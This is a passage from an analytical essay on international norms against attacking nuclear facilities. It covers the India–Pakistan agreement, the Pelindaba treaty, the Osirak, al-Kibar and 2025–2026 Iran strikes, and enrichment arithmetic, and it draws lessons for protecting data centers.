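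Mehmood discusses criticism from Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy analyst, who considers the agreement largely symbolic now that both countries openly have nuclear weapons and satellites can find most nuclear sites. Mehmood replies that the agreement also contains a promise not to attack, which satellite images can't provide. He also argues that the agreement makes commanders seek political approval before they strike a nuclear site, and that it has let both countries spend less on air defenses around their plants. These effects are plausible, but Mehmood infers them mostly from how the agreement ought to work.

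Having only two parties also helps, because if one breaks the agreement, the other knows whom to blame and can respond in kind. Akhtar and Neog give more weight to the pact's narrow scope, and the failed attempts to widen it support their view. In 1994 and 1998, India proposed extending the ban to cities and economic targets, but Pakistan refused. Its conventional forces are much weaker than India's, and it relies on the threat to such targets to deter an invasion. In 1994 it proposed instead that troops, long-range artillery and missiles pull back from the areas facing major cities, but India did not accept. The two rivals have agreed to spare only what neither needs to threaten, which suggests that rivals would struggle to agree on a list of data centers if either side regarded them as economic targets.

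The India–Pakistan agreement protects sites regardless of their purpose, which removes another source of conflict. Because weapons work at a site does not end its protection, neither government can accuse the other of hiding such work there. The agreement also has no inspectors to expel or reports to dispute. However, it does nothing to slow either weapons program, so it only appeals to a government that has given up on stopping its rival's program by force.

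For the same reason, the long record of compliance is weaker evidence that the agreement works than it seems. A promise not to attack is tested when one side has something to gain by attacking. Since 1998 both countries have had nuclear weapons, and neither could expect to disarm the other by bombing a few plants. The fighting was also limited for most of this period. In the February 2019 crisis, India struck a suspected militant base inside Pakistan, but neither side targeted military bases, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. May 2025 was a harder test because air bases were attacked, but there is no public evidence that either government wanted to hit a nuclear site and held back because of the agreement. Mehmood finds no verified case since 1988 of either side planning such an attack. This could mean that the agreement works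 well or that neither side has wanted to attack a nuclear site.

### The African treaty

African states opened the Treaty of Pelindaba for signature in 1996, and it entered into force in 2009. Article 11 (Centre for International Law, *1996 African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty*, 1996) forbids each party to take, assist or encourage any action aimed at an armed attack "by conventional or other means" on nuclear installations in the zone. The treaty defines installations nearly as broadly as the India–Pakistan agreement does. The definition includes reprocessing plants and any "isotope separation plant", which covers enrichment plants because enrichment separates the isotopes of uranium.

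Unlike the 1988 India–Pakistan agreement, the Treaty of Pelindaba also requires its parties to give up nuclear weapons and research on them. They must declare any capability to make such weapons, and destroy the factories or convert them to peaceful use. The drafters added this duty after South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear devices. Each party must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. If all parties comply, every nuclear installation they own is peaceful and open to inspection, so the treaty covers the same types of plant as the 1988 agreement without protecting any weapons work.

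Article 11, however, does not make protection depend on compliance. If inspectors caught a party diverting uranium to a bomb, its enrichment plant would still meet the treaty's definition, and no clause would release the other parties from their promise not to attack it. They could complain to the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, which the treaty set up to oversee compliance, and the matter could go on to the UN Security Council. A party that wanted to be free to attack would have to withdraw, which requires twelve months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify it. That notice period could be longer than the suspected party needs to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

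According to the State Department's analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols I and II to the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* (2011), Pelindaba's drafters were mainly concerned about attacks on reactors and other significant facilities that could spread radiation across borders. That concern would not normally justify protecting an enrichment plant, but the definition they chose includes one. Like the 1988 agreement, Pelindaba does not require an attacker to judge how much radiation a strike would release.

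Its main weakness is that it binds only its members. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes can join protocols in which they promise not to use nuclear weapons against the parties or test them in the zone. The State Department notes that none of the protocols contains an equivalent of Article 11. If the United States ratified the protocols, they would bar it from helping one African party bomb another's reactor, but Article 11 would not stop it from carrying out a conventional raid itself. Only states in the African zone can join the treaty, so the ban can never bind Israel or the United States, both of which have bombed nuclear sites in the Middle East.

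## Osirak and al-Kibar, a safeguarded reactor and an undeclared one

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in June 1981 and a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007. Iraq had declared Osirak and accepted IAEA inspections, while Syria built al-Kibar in secret. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the first attack and did nothing about the second. The contrast suggests a norm that protects only inspected facilities. However, Iran had bombed the Osirak site in 1980 and the United States bombed it again in 1991, and neither attack drew much protest, although Iraq's nuclear work there was under safeguards both times.

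### Osirak, June 1981

Osirak stood at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center near Baghdad. France supplied the reactor exclusively for peaceful purposes, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of attacks and planned attacks since the 1940s. The reactor had not started operating when Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

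Israel's government said that the reactor was about to start up, that Iraq meant to use it to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel would be their main target. It claimed self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Prime Minister Menachem Begin explained the timing by saying that bombing a running reactor would have covered Baghdad in radiation, and that no Israeli government could have considered doing that. David Ivry, who commanded the air force at the time, later said that Israel's red line was the loading of uranium into the reactor.

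Begin's argument illustrates an awkward effect of rules based on danger. A government that wants to spare civilians has to attack before the reactor is fueled, when it has produced nothing and the evidence about what its owner will do with it is weakest.

The evidence that Osirak had a weapons purpose was mostly indirect. India had used a civilian research reactor from Canada for its first nuclear test in 1974. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Fuhrmann notes that Iraq's hostile statements raised further doubts about Osirak. However, the IAEA reported that Iraq was complying with safeguards, and its inspections after the raid found the same. Critics of the raid also argue that the reactor's design made it a poor source of material for bombs.

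Israel could have accepted all of the IAEA's reports and still feared what Iraq would do later. Burrus Carnahan writes in *Protecting Nuclear Facilities from Military Attack* (1992) that inspectors aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for a bomb. A state that already has fresh plutonium metal might need only 7 to 10 days to turn it into a weapon. French technicians were supposed to stay at Osirak continuously as an extra guarantee, but most left early because of the Iran–Iraq War. By 1981 the few who remained could no longer keep constant watch on the nuclear material, which Carnahan thinks may have helped cause the raid.

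### What the Security Council condemned

On 19 June 1981, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack in *Resolution 487* as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and the norms of international conduct. The resolution quotes Article 2(4), the Charter's general ban on force between states. That ban applies whether or not the target is under safeguards, so the Council could have condemned an Israeli attack on an Iraqi barracks on the same ground.

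The Council also considered the attack a serious threat to "the entire IAEA safeguards regime", which it described as the foundation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members noted that Iraq had been a party to the treaty since 1970 and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the IAEA had testified that these safeguards were satisfactorily applied. They also noted that Israel had not joined the treaty.

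These facts suggest why bombing one reactor threatened the whole regime, though the resolution does not spell out the reasoning. A government that accepts inspectors gives up some secrecy to reassure its rivals. If a rival that accepts no such inspections can overrule the inspectors and bomb the site, the government gains less by letting them in. Other governments might then decide that a secret plant is safer than a declared one. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, described the raid as "also an attack on the Agency's safeguards", as quoted by Fuhrmann.

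One reply to this argument is that nobody promised Iraq that accepting safeguards would make its reactor immune from attack. If inspections did protect a site from attack, a government planning to build a bomb would have a strong reason to do the preparatory work there, and its rivals would then trust inspections less.

Resolution 487 is narrower than a general ban on attacking safeguarded facilities. The Council condemned a single attack and called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats" in the future. It also called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions, and it did not imply that uninspected facilities were fair targets.

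The UN Security Council's voting record shows all fifteen members in favor, including the United States. American support for Israel affected the punishment more than the vote. The United States briefly withheld four F-16 fighters from Israel, but it also threatened to review its policy toward the IAEA if the agency suspended Israel. The motion to suspend Israel failed in September 1982. Four years later, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 41/12* still called for safeguards on Israel's nuclear facilities and reaffirmed Iraq's right to compensation. The Assembly considered that Israel had not yet committed to not attacking nuclear facilities, including those under safeguards.

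### Tuwaitha, January 1991

The United States bombed Tuwaitha repeatedly during the 1991 Gulf War. The center still had two small working research reactors, of 5 megawatts and 500 kilowatts. On 23 January General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that both were "gone". The United States relied on a Security Council resolution that authorized "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait, but it did not explain how destroying research reactors served that purpose. Britain's prime minister, John Major, counted nuclear sites among the targets that enabled Iraq to make war.

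Rules based on how dangerous an attack would be would not have protected these reactors. Carnahan points out that the bombing released little or no radioactivity, so Article 56 would not have prohibited the attack even if the article had covered research reactors. He also notes that both reactors fell below the size threshold in a wider ban that Sweden proposed in 1984.

A rule against attacking inspected facilities would have protected the Iraqi sites if the parties had obeyed it during the war. No government is known to have complained to the UN or the IAEA about the attacks. Iraq was slow to tell the IAEA what had been hit, and its ambassador refused to report on the safeguarded material while the air attacks continued. A US official said Washington might discuss the matter at the UN, "but not at the IAEA".

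After the war, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. It had also separated about 3 grams of plutonium illegally from safeguarded reactor fuel, and another 2.26 grams from a fuel rod outside safeguards. In July 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees safeguards, found Iraq in violation of its safeguards agreement. Iraq had misused an inspected site, but only on a laboratory scale, and had done the important weapons work at plants the inspectors had never seen.

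Fuhrmann writes that the bombers also missed some nuclear facilities during the war, partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. Declared sites are the easiest to find, so declaring a site may make it more likely to be hit in a war, even if the weapons work is somewhere else.

In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, which Fuhrmann describes as an enrichment plant, to punish Iraq for not cooperating fully with UN inspectors. The strike was meant to enforce inspections, but in 1981 the United States had voted for a Security Council resolution that treated the bombing of Osirak as a threat to inspections.

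### Al-Kibar, September 2007

Syria, like Iraq, belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but told the IAEA nothing about the large square building at al-Kibar. Outsiders noticed the building around 2004. In March 2007 Israel obtained strong evidence that it held a reactor for producing plutonium. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush refused, explaining in a passage Fuhrmann quotes that an attack without warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback". Israel destroyed the building on 6 September.

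In April 2008, US intelligence officials said publicly that the target was a graphite-moderated reactor, built with North Korean help and close to operating, but not yet loaded with fuel. Some graphite designs produce plutonium that is particularly suitable for weapons. Together with the secrecy, this made a stronger case for a weapons purpose than Israel had at Osirak. But the same officials had only low confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons program, because they had not found a plant for separating the plutonium.

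Syria hid what Israel had destroyed. In letters to the UN three days after the raid, it complained that Israel had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but reported no casualties or material damage and did not mention the target. It then cleared the ruins and put up new buildings. Syria took several weeks to say that Israel had hit an unfinished military building. Israel, which had openly defended the Osirak raid, refused to comment and tried to stop its journalists from reporting this one. In October it confirmed that it had attacked Syria but did not identify the target.

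At first, only Iran, Russia and North Korea publicly condemned the raid. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, later criticized the United States for holding back its information and Israel for acting before inspectors could examine the site. He said he was "horrified" by how little protest there had been.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month, the agency's Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations. This finding came more than three years after the raid, so it can't explain why governments kept quiet in 2007. It concerned Syria's failure to declare the reactor and did not address what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

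### Why the reactions differed

Safeguards are only one of the differences between Osirak and al-Kibar. Other attacks from the same decades help to separate them.

| Attack | Declared site? | During a wider war between the two? | Owner's protest | Security Council reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | Yes | Yes | None at the UN that year | None |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Yes | No | Long diplomatic campaign | Unanimous condemnation |
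| Iraq on Bushehr, 1984–1987 | Yes | Yes | Repeated appeals | No condemnation of the raids |
| United States on Tuwaitha, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Muted | None |
| Israel on al-Kibar, 2007 | No | No | Weak, without naming the target | None |

Iran's 1980 attack is the most useful comparison with the 1981 attack because both hit the same Iraqi reactor. Iranian jets struck Tuwaitha on 30 September, apparently on the way back from another bombing raid, and did only minor damage to Osirak. Iraq did not raise the attack at the UN or the IAEA that year, and nobody condemned Iran, so safeguards were not enough to produce a strong reaction.

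Iran protested repeatedly when Iraq bombed its Bushehr power reactors, but the Security Council was more concerned with ending the war than with particular targets. The IAEA's new director general, Hans Blix, said that the nuclear material at Bushehr was not a significant hazard to the public. Iraq kept up its campaign against Israel over Osirak while its own air force was destroying Bushehr.

The Council did not condemn any of the three wartime attacks on declared sites. The only attack it condemned was Israel's strike on Osirak, when Israel and Iraq were not fighting. This fits Resolution 487's main ground, the ban on initiating the use of force. But Israel also bombed al-Kibar outside a wider war, so war can't explain why the Council didn't condemn Israel in 2007. The formal state of relations can't explain it either, because neither Iraq nor Syria had made peace with Israel.

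Syria's silence is a better explanation. It never asked for a Security Council meeting about the raid, and governments are less likely to condemn an attack when the victim won't say what was attacked. But Syria was probably silent because it could not complain about losing a reactor without admitting that it had secretly built one in violation of its obligations. If so, safeguards still mattered indirectly, since Iraq could support its complaint in 1981 with the IAEA's reports and Syria had nothing similar.

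Israel's silence in 2007 probably helped too, because it gave other governments no public legal claim to reject. Israel had made such a claim in 1981, and Britain rejected it on behalf of the European Community.

Alliances explain less of the difference in reaction. The United States was Israel's ally at the time of both strikes, yet it voted to condemn Israel in 1981. Syria did, however, have fewer supporters than Iraq. Arab governments had campaigned with Iraq at the UN, but most of them said nothing about al-Kibar. When US officials confirmed that the site was a reactor, they also said they understood Israel's action.

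Two raids outside wars are too few to measure how much each of these factors contributed. The cases do suggest that inspections help a government win condemnation of an attack, at least outside a war and if the government has allies. They are much weaker evidence that inspections prevent attacks, since Israel bombed Osirak even though the reactor was under inspection.

### "Devoted to peaceful purposes"

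After the Osirak raid, the IAEA's General Conference spent years trying to turn this kind of condemnation into a general rule. In 1983 Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Mexico, Romania and Venezuela submitted a draft resolution titled *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks*. Resolution 407, adopted that year under the same title, called for an explicit ban on attacking such installations. The word "peaceful", rather than "safeguarded", may have suited sponsors such as Argentina and Brazil, which were then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were developing enrichment plants that the IAEA did not inspect.

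Another 1983 resolution, on Israel's threat to repeat the attack, noted that bombing a nuclear installation with conventional weapons would have serious radiological effects. This was a different reason for protecting such sites, and it applied poorly to Osirak, which had not been fueled when Israel bombed it.

In Resolution 444 of 1985, the IAEA's members recalled urging every possible effort for "the adoption of binding international rules". They probably would not have asked for binding rules if they had thought Resolution 407 already provided them.

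After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the emphasis shifted from facilities' peaceful purposes to the danger of radioactive releases. The IAEA's *Protection of Nuclear Installations Against Armed Attacks* (1987) no longer mentions peaceful purposes in its title, and its preamble stresses releases that could cross borders. Resolution 533, of October 1990, cited both peaceful purposes and radioactive releases and called an international agreement urgent, which again implies that none existed. The United States bombed Tuwaitha about three months later.

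The General Conference's 2009 decision is the most strongly worded of these texts. According to Carlson, it treats any attack or threat against "nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes" as a violation of the UN Charter's principles, international law and the IAEA's Statute. In 2010 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called on all states to abide by the decision. But the Statute lets the General Conference make recommendations to members, not binding rules on the use of force. The decision is evidence of what governments say the law is, though their muted reactions to most of the earlier attacks suggest that they don't always act on it.

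None of the four main texts (Resolutions 407, 444 and 533 and the 2009 decision) makes safeguards a condition of protection. A civilian plant that has never been inspected still counts as peaceful, while an inspected plant arguably does not if its owner secretly plans to make a bomb. Israel put Osirak in the second group, and the "peaceful purposes" wording allowed this because it does not specify who decides whether a plant is peaceful.

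In the 1980s talks on radiological weapons, Japan proposed a safeguards condition that would have given that decision to the IAEA. Pakistan and most developing countries wanted a ban on attacking any nuclear facility, civilian or military, because a narrower ban might seem to approve attacks on everything it left out. The Netherlands and Sweden feared that protecting every facility would legitimize weapons programs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The talks never produced a treaty. Negotiators of a norm for data centers would face the same dispute over whether leaving a facility out implies approval of attacks on it.

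### Safeguards or perceived threat

A handful of famous raids is a poor basis for conclusions about why states attack nuclear facilities. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, and looked for statistical patterns. In the 2009 working-paper version, they describe it as the first study of the question to use a large number of observations. The attacks that were considered but not carried out include Egypt's plans to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967 and American discussions in the early 1960s about attacking China's program. Including them helps to show why some states consider an attack and then hold back.

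The study statistically tested hypotheses drawn from four arguments about why states attack. The clearest result was that violent conflict between two states went with a higher likelihood of targeting. The coefficient was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and was significant at the 1 percent level, which means a result this strong would rarely arise by chance. The coefficient is not a percentage or a multiple of the risk. A rough 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same numbers, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the result on new cases.

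*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) reports that states are much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian countries than democracies. Fuhrmann and Kreps also write that a history of violent conflict is "typically necessary" for an actual attack. Fuhrmann lists similar foreign policy interests as another influence on how threatening a program looks. Other factors that seem important, such as the chance of success and what the attacker might lose, were often statistically insignificant.

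These findings are about perceived threat and don't isolate the effect of safeguards. A study of that effect would have to compare inspected and uninspected facilities whose owners looked equally dangerous to their rivals, and there are few such pairs. By the authors' count, the only peacetime strikes between 1941 and 2012 were on Osirak and al-Kibar, and the data end in 2000, before the al-Kibar strike. The analysis therefore can't settle whether inspections in Iraq made an attack less likely.

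Fuhrmann argues that safeguards failed to reassure Israel because rivals with a history of war tend to assume the worst about each other. Even if a government accepts thorough inspections, its rivals may not be reassured, though refusing inspections can make them more suspicious. On this account, safeguards mainly reassure countries that were never likely to attack.

The paper also found little sign that fear of international condemnation deters attacks. Some individual decisions suggest otherwise. Bush worried about the political reaction to bombing al-Kibar, and Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. India held back in the 1980s partly because officials expected the world to condemn an attack. Kahuta was not under safeguards, so India's restraint did not come from a special rule for inspected sites.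 Fear of condemnation may deter some governments, even if the effect is too weak to show up across all the cases.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the media suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries attacked each other directly in 2024, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025.

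## Iran's enrichment plants, bombed while under safeguards

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Both countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The main targets were under IAEA safeguards when the bombing began in June 2025, as Osirak had been in 1981. The inspectors had no complaint against Iraq at the time of that raid, but the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. Iran had also enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above the level that power reactors use.

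### What the attackers hit

On 13 June Israel destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, one of the places where Iran was making 60 percent enriched uranium, along with the site's power supply and backup generators. Satellite images later pointed to direct hits on the underground enrichment halls too, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025). Bombs that day also damaged a chemical laboratory, a uranium conversion plant, a factory that made fuel for Tehran's research reactor, and an unfinished plant for processing enriched uranium metal, all at Isfahan. About a week later Israel struck six more buildings there, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (3)* (2025).

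Israel also bombed workshops in Karaj and Tehran that made centrifuge parts. On 19 June it hit the Khondab research reactor, which was still under construction and held no nuclear material.

The American strikes on 22 June hit Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. In the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025), Director General Rafael Grossi said that nobody could yet determine the damage inside Fordow's enrichment halls.

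Recorded damage to nuclear sites was lower in the 2026 war. The IAEA's early June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), lists no new strikes on Fordow or Isfahan.

| Site | June 2025 | From 28 February 2026 | Safeguards status before the bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, two enrichment plants | Hit by Israel and the United States | Entrance buildings damaged by 3 March; Iran reported more attacks on 12 and 21 March | Declared and inspected |
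| Fordow enrichment plant | Hit by the United States | No strike listed | Declared and inspected |
| Isfahan conversion and fuel plants | Hit by Israel and the United States | No strike listed | Declared and inspected |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Hit, according to Iran | No strike listed | Declared on 12 June 2025, never inspected |
| Khondab research reactor | Hit on 19 June | No strike listed | Declared, unfinished, no nuclear material |
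| Khondab heavy water plant | Damaged | Severely damaged; Iran reported an attack on 27 March | Not classed as a nuclear facility |
| Karaj and Tehran centrifuge workshops | Hit | No strike listed | Once monitored under the 2015 nuclear deal; no access since 2021 |
| Bushehr power plant | Not hit | Structure 350 meters from the reactor damaged | Declared and inspected |

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The June 2025 attacks affected seven that held nuclear material, plus the empty reactor at Khondab and, if Iran is right, the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The other 13 were unaffected, including the Tehran research reactor and three small research reactors at Isfahan, where bombs wrecked other parts of the nuclear complex. Nearly all 22 had the same inspection status, so that can't explain the choice of targets, whereas their usefulness for making bomb material explains it much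 better.

The IAEA reported no increase in radiation outside the bombed sites. There was some contamination inside Natanz, and the main concern was the chemical toxicity of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin.

### What landed near Bushehr

Bushehr is Iran's only operating nuclear power plant, so it is the one Iranian facility that clearly fits the definition in Article 56 of Additional Protocol I. The protocol did not bind any of the three states at war.

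On the evening of 17 March 2026, a projectile landed on the grounds of Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA confirmed that it destroyed a structure 350 meters from the reactor but did not damage the reactor or injure staff (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). The agency gave no details about the projectile. A week later, Iran reported that another had landed on the premises, again without damaging the plant (IAEA statement in Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges ‘maximum restraint’*, 2026). Grossi responded to further reports on 26 March (ANI, *IAEA chief expresses "deep concern" over strikes on Iran's Bushehr NPP*, 2026) and 4 April (UN notice, 2026).

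The IAEA's June report dates Iran's notices differently, to 4, 17 and 24 March and 27 April. If the months of the first and last dates were swapped, giving 17, 24 and 27 March and 4 April, the two records would almost match, so they may describe the same four incidents.

The June report does not name an attacker or mention anyone claiming the plant as a target. The evidence is consistent with a weapon aimed at something nearby, a stray weapon or a deliberate near miss. Under the "aimed at" wording of the India–Pakistan agreement, that uncertainty could excuse whoever fired, but Article 56 can also cover attacks on nearby targets.

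David Dalton (2026) reported in *IAEA's Grossi Says Iran Nuclear Plant Strike Risks Crossing 'Reddest Line'* that Grossi warned the strike risked crossing the "reddest line" of nuclear safety. Muthukumar argues that the absence of a radioactive release afterwards proves little about legality, which depends on whether the attacker assessed the foreseeable risk beforehand.

The reactor's survival is only weak evidence for a norm protecting power reactors. Israel and the United States may have spared it because of the danger to civilians, but they also had little reason to bomb it if their aim was to stop enrichment.

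### How much of the work is done at fuel grade

Iran said its enrichment plants made fuel, and Israel said they were part of a weapons program. The same plants could serve either purpose, because most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it is enriched enough for reactor fuel.

Engineers measure that effort in separative work units. An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and leftover "tails" with less. If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, the work is:

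Separative work = P·V(x of product) + T·V(x of tails) − F·V(x of feed)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

Natural uranium contains about 0.711 percent uranium-235. With tails of 0.3 percent, making 1 kg of 90 percent uranium takes about 218 kg of natural uranium and leaves 217 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the enrichment takes about 193 separative work units.

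If the operator stops at 4 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, and later enriches that material to 90 percent, the first stage takes 143 units of work and the second about 50, assuming the second stage strips its leftovers only down to natural grade so they can be reused as feed. So 74 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel. The same method gives the other rows below.

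| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Work remaining | Share of work already done | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 units | 0% | 1 year |
| 4 percent | 27 kg | 50 units | 74% | 94 days |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 16 units | 92% | 29 days |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 4 units | 98% | 8 days |

The last column is for a hypothetical plant that needs a year to produce one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 90 percent, starting from natural uranium. It excludes the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and fill them with gas. The shares depend only slightly on the tails. At 0.2 percent tails, the total rises to 227 units, and the share of the work done by the time the uranium reaches 4 percent rises to 78 percent.

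The numbers are so lopsided because enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238. Enriching natural uranium to 4 percent reduces 218 kg of material to 27 kg, which leaves much less to process after that.

On 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, enriching it further to produce about 290 kg at 90 percent would take roughly 1,200 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort), compared with more than 56,000 if Iran started from natural uranium. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Associated Press that the stock could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

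A line between fuel and weapons work can therefore rest on the enrichment level, the size of the stock and how often inspectors check both, but not on the type of machine or how much work a plant does. The 2015 nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, which still left Iran almost three quarters of the way to weapons material by this measure. Such a cap is useful because it makes the remaining enrichment take longer. At the imaginary plant, a government that breaks a 4 percent limit needs about three months to reach weapons material, while one that already has enough 60 percent uranium needs about a week.

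Inspectors have to detect diversion before the owner can finish enriching the uranium for a bomb. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, roughly a bomb's worth, within one month. That leaves ample time if the owner has only reactor fuel, but it is too slow at the imaginary plant if the owner has 60 percent uranium. A similar line for computing would need an equivalent of the enrichment level, something inspectors can measure that changes well before the forbidden product exists.

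### Whether an enrichment plant is a military objective

Israel said it attacked to stop Iran from completing a nuclear weapon. Israel and the United States have long accused Iran of wanting one. In September 2026, President Trump said he was ready to bomb "Pickaxe", a fortified underground site near Natanz, if such a threat arose, according to LB.ua's *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's reporting. Iran says it enriches uranium only for civilian use and that the attacks on its safeguarded sites violated the UN Charter.

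The accusation about Iran's intentions is meant to justify both going to war and, under a separate body of law, treating the enrichment plants as lawful targets during the war. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), by Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann, takes it as given that Israel and the United States violated the rules on going to war, and analyzes only whether the plants were lawful targets.

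Dumont and Budelmann start by presuming that the plants were civilian, because no military command controlled them. Lawyers disagree about how much evidence of military use or purpose it takes to overcome that presumption. On the broadest view, which they attribute to Yoram Dinstein, infrastructure such as bridges and railways becomes a military objective once fighting starts, because armies could use it. Michael Schmitt requires a "reasonable likelihood" of military use. Others look for an actual intention to use the object for military advantage.

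Assuming reports of 60 percent enrichment were accurate, Dumont and Budelmann conclude that the plants met even the strictest of these standards. They see no plausible civilian reason to enrich uranium so far beyond the level of reactor fuel. They classify the plants as at least dual use and therefore lawful targets, subject to proportionality and precaution. IAEA records partly support this. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60 percent. Its Tehran research reactor needs 20 percent fuel, which is a civilian explanation for the 20 percent stock but not for the 60 percent stock.

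But 60 percent uranium is better evidence that Iran wanted the option of a bomb than that it had decided to build one. A government might also produce it as leverage in negotiations. In its finding of 12 June, the Board cited undeclared material and poor cooperation but did not say that Iran was building a weapon. If a "reasonable likelihood" is enough, the plants that made the 60 percent uranium probably qualified as military objectives. If the law requires an intention to use the material in a weapon, the case is weaker than Dumont and Budelmann suggest.

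Their argument is also stronger for some buildings than others. It is strongest for the pilot plant at Natanz, where the IAEA had recorded production of uranium enriched to 60 percent. At Isfahan, none of the four buildings damaged on the first day was an enrichment plant. An attacker could say that the conversion plant supplied uranium to the centrifuges, or that the metal plant would help make bomb parts. The factory making fuel for the Tehran reactor had an obvious civilian use, so bombing it needed a separate justification.

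The Israeli military reportedly regards the sites as purely military objectives. On that view, damage to any part of them, or harm to the people inside, does not count as civilian harm when the attacker assesses proportionality. Critics cited by Dumont and Budelmann reply that the staff of a dual-use site, and parts of the site itself, can remain civilian. Dumont and Budelmann consider the deliberate killing of Iranian nuclear scientists unlawful, even if the buildings they worked in were lawful targets. A 1989 US military memo treated key weapons scientists as "quasi-combatants", but most experts reject this.

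Dumont and Budelmann would also apply the customary duty of particular care to enrichment plants, because of the toxic gas. They note that Israel gave warnings before at least some strikes.

Safeguards are not part of this legal test. Inspections matter only as evidence, and in Iran's case the inspectors' measurements were some of the best evidence for the attackers' argument.

### The loss of access

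On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing started, and they have never seen the plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that the attackers bombed, but the IAEA still does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

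The IAEA stopped its inspections as soon as the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June because of the danger. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections at a meeting in Cairo, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, when the IAEA's Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium stock.

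By late February 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility except one in early construction that held no nuclear material, but it had not let them into any of the bombed ones. In a letter of 2 February it called normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats against it continued. Grossi replied that cooperation could not be conditional on removing perceived threats. The inspectors stopped work again when the second war began, and returned to Bushehr in June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported in November that Bushehr was the only site they had inspected in the previous quarter.

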